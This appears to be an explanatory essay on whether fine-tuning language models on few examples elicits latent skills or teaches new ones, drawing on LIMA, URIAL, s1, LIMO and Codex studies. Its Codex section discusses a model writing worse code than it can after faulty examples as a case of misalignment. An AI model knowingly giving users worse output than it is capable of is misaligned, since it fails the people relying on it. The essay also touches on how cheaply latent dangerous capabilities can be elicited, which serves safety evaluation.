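# When Fine-Tuning on a Few Examples Elicits a Skill and When It Teaches One

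## The difference between eliciting a skill and teaching one

Developers train large language models in stages, and a short late stage sometimes improves a model's performance far more than the amount of data would suggest. The extra training may have brought out a skill the model already had but wasn't showing, which researchers call elicitation, or it may have taught the model something it lacked. Test scores alone are rarely enough to tell which happened.

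An experiment at the chip maker Nvidia shows the difficulty. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) gave 256 problems from school mathematics competitions to Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights). With twenty worked solutions in the prompt, 5.38% of the model's attempts were right. Training it further on those twenty solutions raised the figure to 17.10%, and training on fifty raised it to 19.29%. The problems are hard, and a specialised mathematics model more than twice the size got 11.72% right.

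Du and colleagues argue that the twenty solutions can hardly carry much new factual knowledge. They interpret the gain as a change of strategy, towards long written reasoning in which the model explores, checks and corrects its work. On that reading, the model mostly had the ability already. The results for smaller models in the same family are consistent with this. Trained on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter version only just beat the specialised model and the 7-billion-parameter version fell short of it, so something already inside the larger model seems to have mattered.

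But something in the solutions mattered too. QwQ-32B-Preview, a separate model built for long reasoning, wrote them. When volunteers with competition experience wrote four successive versions of solutions to the same pool of fifty problems, training on any version left Qwen2.5-32B scoring between 3.88% and 5.51%. If examples only need to elicit a skill the model already has, it is odd that careful human solutions failed to do so. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles were partly to blame, which may be right, but they did not isolate that cause.

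### How the training works

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus. The result is a base model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, which continues whatever text it receives and is not yet an assistant. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is post-training.

The form of post-training that matters most here is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take inputs paired with answers, called demonstrations, and adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give those answers. In the Nvidia experiment, each demonstration was a competition problem with a solution of roughly 3,500 tokens, so the twenty examples came to about 70,000 tokens, and the model went through them fifty times. Qwen2.5's developers used over a million demonstrations to fine-tune their own models, according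 to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

Fine-tuning works by reducing the cross-entropy loss. For an input *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*, the loss is −log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to that answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. An answer with probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, an answer with probability 1/8 has a loss of three bits, and a near-certain answer has a loss close to zero. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss is also the length of the message that would convey the answer to someone who has a copy of the same model.

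The loss has no term for where an answer came from or how the model produced it. It falls as the model assigns higher probability to answers like those demonstrated, and it falls in the same way whether training revived an old skill or built a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) makes the related point that supervised fine-tuning is imitation, which can be weak or strong depending on what the demonstrations contain.

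Fine-tuning doesn't have to update all of a model's weights, either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. These amount to less than 1% of the model's parameters, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). That can be enough for a large change. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), fine-tuning a version of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA on fewer than 17,000 examples made it competitive with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

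### What "capable" meant in the Codex paper

Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) made an early attempt to say when a model has a skill that it does not show. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a family of GPT models fine-tuned on public Python code. In an appendix on alignment, they call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent, and they list conditions sufficient to establish that a model has it.

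There are two ways to show that a model already has a skill. One is to get it to perform the task through prompt engineering (rewording the input), fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, "model surgery" (directly changing the model's internals), or some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The other is to find another task that the model can do only by also doing the task in question. This second method may show that the model holds the information a task requires, but leave open whether anyone can get the model to perform that task as such.

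Since the conditions are only sufficient, a failed attempt at elicitation is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill. Du and colleagues compared learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when training Qwen2.5-32B on the fifty solutions. The model reached 19.29% with the rate they chose, 6.52% with a rate ten times higher, and 8.53% with a rate ten times lower. A researcher who had tried only one of the worse rates could easily have concluded that the skill was missing.

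Success is harder to interpret than the definition suggests, because "much less data" has no number attached. Codex is at one extreme. Chen and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens, and fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter model took about as much computation as its original pretraining. Before fine-tuning, a GPT model of that size solved none of their 164 test problems at the first attempt; afterwards, Codex solved 28.8%. This looks like teaching, especially since starting from a pretrained GPT model made training faster but gave no better final result than starting without one. So most of what Codex needed for the test was in the code it was trained on. Twenty competition solutions are at the opposite extreme. It is less clear how to classify a thousand demonstrations, or the Qwen team's million, which are still few beside a pretraining corpus. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wanted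 a threshold for a closely related claim and concluded that there is no principled way to choose one.

Even an agreed threshold would leave the harder problem of telling whether fine-tuning used an existing capability or added a new one. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a single sentence that contains the combination to their safe. The model did not have the combination before. The combination is a fact, and the definition concerns skills, but the same problem arises when a model learns to use an invented notation whose rules fit on one page. A small dataset is therefore not enough to establish elicitation, and the definition has to rely on its clause about harnessing latent capabilities. That clause is circular as a test, because knowing whether fine-tuning harnessed a latent capability requires already knowing whether there was one.

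Li and Liu try to break the circle by looking at what the base model can produce before any fine-tuning. They start from an idealised picture in which post-training stays close to the base model and only reweights its answers:

*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(−*E*(*x*,*y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *p*₀ is the base model's probability for an answer and *q* is the probability after training. *E* is low for answers that the training favours, *β* sets how strongly the procedure holds the model near its starting point, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Because the formula multiplies *p*₀, training of this kind can make a rare answer common but cannot raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero.

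Language models give almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so zero probability is not a useful boundary between eliciting a skill and teaching one. Li and Liu propose a practical boundary, the "accessible support", which is the set of behaviours a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Making behaviours in this set more frequent is elicitation. Enlarging the set is what they call capability creation, and it corresponds to teaching when demonstrations are what enlarge it. For example, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues drew a hundred attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked. For about 40% of the problems, then, Codex could produce a correct program but seldom did, and further training that made it do so on the first attempt would count as elicitation.

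This is an improvement, since one can run the test before training and independently of it. But it still leaves a number unspecified, namely how many attempts the base model gets. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 64 attempts will produce a solution about 6% of the time, and 10,000 attempts almost always will. The same fine-tuning run then counts as creation with 64 attempts and as elicitation with 10,000. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it. The published scores do not settle the case of Qwen2.5-32B either. Du and colleagues drew 64 attempts per problem and reported the average accuracy and the accuracy of the majority answer, which was 13.28% for the base model. So the right answer was sometimes the most common one even when most single attempts failed. But one cannot tell from either score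 how often the right answer appeared at all among the 64 attempts, which is what Li and Liu's test needs.

### Misaligned or merely incompetent

Chen and colleagues defined capability in order to classify a failure. Codex tends to write worse code when a programmer's existing code contains subtle mistakes than when it is clean. They call a system incompetent if it can do no better in that situation, and misaligned if it can but still writes worse code because its training rewarded text that resembles what came before.

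Under their fuller definition, a model is misaligned with a user's intent if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, is capable of the preferred output, and can tell apart the situations in which the user wants each. The last two conditions depend on what counts as capability, so any uncertainty about that also makes it uncertain whether a model is misaligned.

Chen and colleagues based their verdict on an experiment that placed three solved examples before each new programming task. The solutions were correct in some prompts and contained small mistakes, such as an off-by-one error, in others. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap widened as the models grew. An explicit instruction to write correct code even if the examples were faulty helped only a little. The performance after correct examples showed that the model could write better code. The verdict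 also depended on Codex being able to tell whether the user wanted correct code. The researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would easily get the model to detect the instruction, but they did not report doing this fine-tuning.

The verdict of misalignment depends on that assumption. It stands if the fine-tuning would have brought out an ability to detect the instruction. But if the fine-tuning would have taught that ability, Codex did not have it at the time, and by the paper's own definition the experiment has not shown misalignment. Chen and colleagues discuss a different worry, that faulty code might disrupt the model's performance simply because it is unlike the training data. They reasonably answer that GitHub is full of faulty code, but they do not answer the question of whether fine-tuning would elicit the ability or teach it.

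### What a latent skill costs to unlock

The distinction also matters to anyone who tests a model before release. If the model fails at a dangerous task, the capability may be latent or absent, and Donoway and colleagues point out that both cases can produce exactly the same score. People with modest resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with little data and computation, but they face a higher and more predictable barrier if the capability is absent. *Bits That Count*, a study of how much information fine-tuning has to supply, reports that a single example is sometimes enough for elicitation.

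Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent capabilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* suggests that it is often safer to assume a model encountered a skill in pretraining, because it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

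For misuse, however, the important question is how much effort it takes to make a model perform a dangerous task, and that doesn't depend only on whether the model already had the skill. A dangerous procedure that fits on one page might be easy to teach, while a latent skill might be hard to elicit without the right demonstrations. For example, twenty solutions written by a reasoning model were enough for Qwen2.5-32B, but fifty written by humans were not. Diagnosing misalignment is different because it depends on what the model could already do, however hard that is to find out.

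Researchers have proposed four measures that might replace the vague "much less data" in the Codex definition. The simplest is the number of examples. The fact that a small number sometimes suffices is a main piece of evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which claims that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Donoway and colleagues instead count bits, using excess description length, which estimates how much generalisable information a model absorbs from the training answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The fourth measure is compute, expressed as the ratio of arithmetic operations in fine-tuning to those in pretraining. This ratio was close to one for the largest Codex model.

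## Fine-tuning on a thousand conversations

The case for using the number of examples to judge whether fine-tuning elicited or taught a skill rests largely on an experiment with chat. In early 2023, developers usually turned a base model into an assistant with huge sets of demonstrations, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards answers that people prefer. *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"; Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a thousand demonstrations and no reinforcement learning, and people often liked the resulting assistant at least as much as the commercial products of the day. The experiment is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to pick up the format of a chat assistant, but much weaker evidence about where the model's skills came from, because the main test was which answers people preferred.

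### The LIMA experiment

Zhou and colleagues started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. Their 1,000 demonstrations came to about 750,000 tokens. Four hundred were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Another 200 came from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short creative writing, and 50 from a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. Each demonstration was a single prompt and response rather than a longer conversation.

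They wanted varied prompts and uniform responses. From Stack Exchange they took highly rated questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. They also dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit material by hand because popular replies there are often jokes. They wrote their own responses in one tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

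The researchers trained the model for fifteen passes through the data but kept a version from between the fifth and tenth, which they chose by looking at its answers to 50 held-out prompts. They chose by hand because perplexity, the usual guide, didn't track the quality of the model's answers. Perplexity, which rises with a model's average loss, got worse on Stack Exchange answers outside the training set while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's own answers improved.

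In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answer to a prompt with another model's and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. Of the 300 prompts, 70 came from Reddit and 230 from a second group of the researchers. The two groups had been in contact beforehand, which left some shared assumptions in the data, according to the paper.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other model preferred |
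|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's answers were as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. When people preferred one answer, they chose GPT-4's about three times as often as LIMA's.

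The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative because both assistants start from LLaMA 65B and differ only in their fine-tuning. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations, 52 times as many as LIMA, but was less popular. This comparison can't show what pretraining contributed, because both models had the same pretraining. The four commercial models differ from LIMA in both pretraining and post-training, so GPT-4's lead could come from either.

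Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, rating half of them excellent and 12% as failures. Most of those prompts resembled a training example in format, so they assembled 20 that did not. Of the answers to these, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. The sample is tiny, but the assistant's manner seems to have carried over to new kinds of requests.

### Quality, diversity and quantity

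To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the answers from 1 to 6. The average grade was 3.83 with 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, 3.33 without the filters, and 3.49 with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data in steps from 2,000 to 32,000 examples did not improve the grades. They concluded that good responses and varied prompts matter more than quantity, though they acknowledged that Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in ways other than prompt variety.

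The grading scheme makes these numbers hard to interpret. ChatGPT's instructions reserved the top grade for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and gave an insightful and detailed but badly organised answer a 5. The filters selected for length and voice as well as votes, so the half-point gain from filtering may reflect better content or just tidier form. If the grades mostly reflect form, the flat curve from 2,000 to 32,000 examples shows only that the model had learned the form by 2,000.

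Later work also casts doubt on the value of careful selection. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) uses a much cruder method, taking the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca's training set. Model judges consistently preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's data, even though the two wrote answers of similar length. LIMA is still taught as a lesson about well-chosen examples. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares it to students who already know the answer without being aware of it. This comparison assumes that the model had the skill before fine-tuning, which the experiment would have to establish.

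### Thirty dialogues and six layouts

Because LIMA had been fine-tuned only on single exchanges, it did poorly in longer conversations. In six of ten test conversations, it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and twenty adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

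Similarly, LIMA could not reliably follow a prescribed structure, such as a summary in bullet points. After training on six more examples with formatting constraints, it did much better on the few such requests the researchers tried. For example, it produced a marketing plan under the headings a user had specified, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

Zhou and colleagues take the dialogue result as support for the view that pretraining had already supplied the ability. The small number of dialogues can't establish this by itself. Better evidence is that almost half of the model's replies in conversation were excellent before it had seen any demonstration dialogue. By Li and Liu's standard, the behaviour was already accessible, and the 30 dialogues made it more frequent.

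### Two claims in one hypothesis

LIMA tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which Zhou and colleagues make two claims. The first is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining". The second is that alignment, the later training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a forum quarrel, a news story or a helpful answer, and on this view, alignment trains it to produce the helpful answer.

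LIMA predicts from this that a small set of examples should be enough if later training only has to teach a format. Its results support the prediction for chat, but they don't confirm the claim about where the model's skills come from. A small set would also be enough if the examples taught a simple new skill, or if the test prompts didn't require any skill that was in doubt.

The hypothesis is also vaguely worded. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who restate it in terms of program length, point out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definitions in it. Supporters have cited small datasets, small numbers of updated parameters and the success of prompting alone, without showing that these reflect one underlying fact, and critics have exploited the same vagueness. "Alignment" is also vague. If it covers all post-training, Codex is an obvious problem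 for the second claim. If it covers only training in how to talk to users, the claim is much easier to defend, but also close to true by definition.

### A prompt in place of fine-tuning

At the end of 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provided more direct evidence for the claim about format by comparing base and tuned models one token at a time. The researchers had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

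The chat model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and the words that introduce a list or a refusal. The two models mostly agreed on words that carried facts. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Researchers still describe the hypothesis this way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, reports that changes concentrate in early tokens and markers of style.

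However, at every step the base model received the chat model's answer up to that point, so the percentages show that it could continue a good answer, but not that it would have produced one on its own. In an answer of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about sixteen tokens, and a single token can decide whether the model helps or refuses. The average also gives a token that completes a word the same weight as the token that states the answer. In a solution to a competition problem, one word that starts a check of the working might determine the result but would barely change the percentages.

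Lin and colleagues then tried to do without fine-tuning altogether. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed text of 1,011 tokens before every question. The text consists of general instructions and three sample questions with answers, one on renewable energy, one on questioning a suspect lawfully, and one that declines to help torture a friend. The answers imitate ChatGPT's manner, with a friendly opening and, where it suits, numbered points. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the safety of their answers to 200 harmful ones. The average scores were:

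| Base model | Question in a simple template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

People who compared answers to 100 of the prompts saw no difference in over 70% of cases. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model.

This is better evidence of elicitation than LIMA, because the weights did not change. Three sample answers can't contain the information needed for a thousand assorted questions, and a different set of three did just as well. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that even the sample questions were almost unnecessary. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. On first replies,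 a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.99 with URIAL's three examples and 6.94 with the answers alone. With no examples it scored 6.52, provided that it always chose the most probable token after a penalty for repetition. Part of a base model's apparent inability to follow instructions therefore comes from how its tokens are sampled.

But Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL matched tuned models mostly on the base models Lin and colleagues had already tested. Across nine base models, the developer's tuned version always had the higher average score. On first replies alone, URIAL scored higher with Llama-2-70B and the original Mistral-7B, both from the earlier study, and lower with the other seven. With Llama-3-70B, a newer model, URIAL averaged 6.40 and the tuned version 8.74. The gap was 3.55 points in mathematics and 3.50 in coding, but 2.00 in the humanities, which is roughly what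 one would expect if the developer's tuning had added skill as well as style.

I would not lean on that breakdown, though the direction is suggestive.

The averages include second replies, where URIAL does worse because each of its examples contains only one exchange. The pattern also reverses with GPT-4, where the gap is 0.82 in mathematics and 4.02 in the humanities. In any case, when a prompt falls short of a tuned model, the developer's training may have taught something, or the prompt may have elicited less than it could have. Lin and colleagues themselves expected that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still need fine-tuning.

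Their study also contains a case that supports the hypothesis's first claim but not its second. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that the company was now Meta, while the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct denied any change. The base model had the fact from pretraining, which fits the first claim. But contrary to the second, fine-tuning had done more than choose a format, since the tuned model got a question wrong that the base model could answer correctly.

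### What raters reward

Nearly all of these scores come from a person or a model judging which answer looks better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how misleading such judgments can be. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. The answers came from public sources, mostly from roughly 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online. The largest training set had 150 million tokens, about 200 times as many as LIMA's.

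About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with checkable answers, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. These tests covered academic knowledge, factual questions and the programming problems that Chen and colleagues had written for Codex. On Natural Questions, the factual test, training on the broad mixture lowered the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31.

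The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a point about reinforcement learning with the same sequence of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but got the content completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise can easily miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as theirs, so using a model as the judge does not solve the problem.

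This bears on URIAL's scores. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B plain sample answers, GPT-4 rated its factuality at 3.56. When they used URIAL's instructions and restyled answers, the rating was 4.16. The ratings can't show whether the new prompt drew out more accurate answers or GPT-4 found equally accurate answers more convincing because of their style.

For LIMA the problem is worse, because Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on tasks with checkable answers and did not compare LIMA with a well-prompted LLaMA 65B. Their experiment shows that a thousand examples can give a base model a consistent and popular way of answering. It doesn't test whether the fine-tuned model could do anything the base model could not, or whether it answered more questions correctly. That would require measuring correctness before and after fine-tuning, as later researchers did when they tested the hypothesis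 with increasing amounts of data.

The imitation study challenges LIMA's evidence more than its conclusion. Gudibande and colleagues agree that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining. In their tests, scores rose with larger base models but not with more imitation data, which supports this view better than any preference vote. But narrow data did help. After training on 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of Natural Questions, the two LLaMA models scored 22 and 27. The gain might reflect new knowledge, better access to old knowledge, or practice in answering briefly. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right fact. The lower scores after training on the broad mixture therefore don't necessarily mean that the models lost knowledge.

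The study's negative conclusion about imitation has held up less well. It found that fine-tuning small base models on another model's ordinary chat answers could not improve their problem solving with modest resources. Two years later, Du and colleagues got more correct answers from a model by fine-tuning it on twenty solutions written by a reasoning model. Imitating another model can therefore change more than style, at least when the base model is stronger and the demonstrations include the reasoning steps.

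## Whether small training sets reach a model's full performance

If fine-tuning only brings out skills that a model already has, we might expect scores to rise over the first few examples and then level off. The LIMA experiment couldn't test this because it scored responses by preference rather than correctness. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) used tasks with checkable answers and found that scores kept rising as the training sets grew. In early 2025, two groups reported that training on a thousand or fewer worked solutions could make an existing model competitive with OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because one solution in the later experiments was about as long as several dozen in the earlier one.

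### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, answering factual questions that take two steps, programming, and following detailed instructions. They trained separate copies of the smaller models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as were available. There were only 7,500 mathematics examples and 2,700 two-step questions.

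The scores roughly followed a power law:

*P* = *a* · *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *P* is the percentage score, *D* is the number of examples, and the researchers fitted *a* and *b* separately for each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66, so the formula gives about 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The measured score with 1,000 examples was 46.5%, close to the formula's 48%.

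The same formula passes 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it can't hold indefinitely. The rate of improvement also differs widely between fits. For Llama-3-8B on programming, *b* is 23.43, so ten times as much data raises the score by only about a tenth, which one could reasonably call levelling off.

The choice of model often mattered more than the amount of data. On mathematics, the fitted curve for Llama-3-70B gives about 53% after 100 examples, more than the 8-billion-parameter model scored after 1,000.

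Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand demonstrations and tested it on GSM8K. It solved 14.7% of the problems, while the copy trained on a thousand mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA paper's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. The mathematics-trained model was trained on problems just like those in the test, so the difference in accuracy may overstate the difference in skill. But GPT-4o's preferences clearly did not indicate which model got more answers right.

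### Errors of format and errors of reasoning

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the Llama-3 models' wrong answers. The demonstrations followed a fixed layout, splitting a question into smaller ones, answering each and then stating the final answer. Layout errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data.

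The paper also reports that total errors tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors (*r*² of 0.98 versus 0.93 for Llama-3-8B on mathematics). This adds little, because the comparison covers only four versions of the model and both kinds of error fell with training. The timing is better evidence, since the model's score should have stopped rising at about 100 examples if it had only needed to learn the format.

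The later examples must therefore have done something else, but they may not have taught a new skill. They may have made the model apply an old one more reliably, as someone who already knows long division makes fewer mistakes after a week of exercises. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively. A rising curve is good evidence that a few examples are not enough for the best score, but weak evidence about whether the remaining examples elicited a skill or taught one.

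### News from after pretraining

Information that did not exist during pretraining allows a cleaner test. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ends. For each they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a copy that they had first fine-tuned on older two-step questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

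| | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Fine-tuned copy, direct | Fine-tuned copy, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the news | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After training on the news | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct questions were part of the training on the news, so high scores on them in the middle row show little more than memorisation. Scores on the two-step questions, which were not part of that training, rose by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning can therefore supply facts that a model then uses. This rules out the superficial alignment hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, which is that all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The earlier LIMA paper made the weaker claim that the knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining.

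Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model learn new facts, but their results don't really support this. The fine-tuned copy was already 15 points ahead on two-step questions before it saw any news, and training on the news widened the lead by only three points. Practice made a much bigger difference when the event was in the prompt, where the fine-tuned copy gained 44 points and the base model gained 22. Practice therefore seems to have improved how the model used information in its prompt.

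### A thousand long solutions

The two studies from early 2025 are *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *LIMO*, short for "Less Is More for Reasoning" (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions with a long chain of thought, the same kind of self-correcting written reasoning as in the Nvidia experiment.

Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google Gemini reasoning model write the solutions. They removed badly formatted items and every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7-billion-parameter version could already answer. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions. These questions and a few hundred items from sources they trusted made up a set of 1,000 examples, averaging about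 4,700 tokens each.

Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, kept those that much stronger reasoning models often failed to solve, and balanced the topics. This left 817 problems. They gathered solutions from people and several models, dropped those with wrong answers, and selected for clear structure, full explanation and frequent checking. Each training example could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

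Both groups tested their models on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 500 easier competition problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Test | Before s1 training | After | Before LIMO training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

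The "before" columns show results for the same model, which differ because the groups tested it differently. Muennighoff and colleagues reached the s1 paper's headline AIME figure of 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would otherwise have stopped reasoning.

Both papers explain the gains as elicitation. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was exposed to a lot of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on how hard the task is. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the s1 result shows the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights.

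The Qwen team had already fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so some of what the thousand solutions brought out may have come from that fine-tuning rather than from pretraining. The Nvidia experiment is better evidence about pretraining because Du and colleagues got their gain from twenty solutions with the base version of the same model.

### What later tests found

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, retested the released models, averaging eight attempts at each AIME problem. LIMO scored 53.8%, close to its published result. The original s1 model scored 35.8%, about 20 points below its headline figure. Sun and colleagues note that published scores sometimes come from a single run, which can inflate them. The test has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points in a single run.

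The same caution applies to the s1 paper's own test of whether performance levels off. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, against 50.0% for the selected thousand, a difference of one problem. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set, so the result is consistent with either a plateau or a substantial gain.

Sun and colleagues therefore ran a larger test. They sorted the AIME problems into four levels by how well various models did on them, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different numbers of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model.

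| Training solutions | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Hardest (4) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

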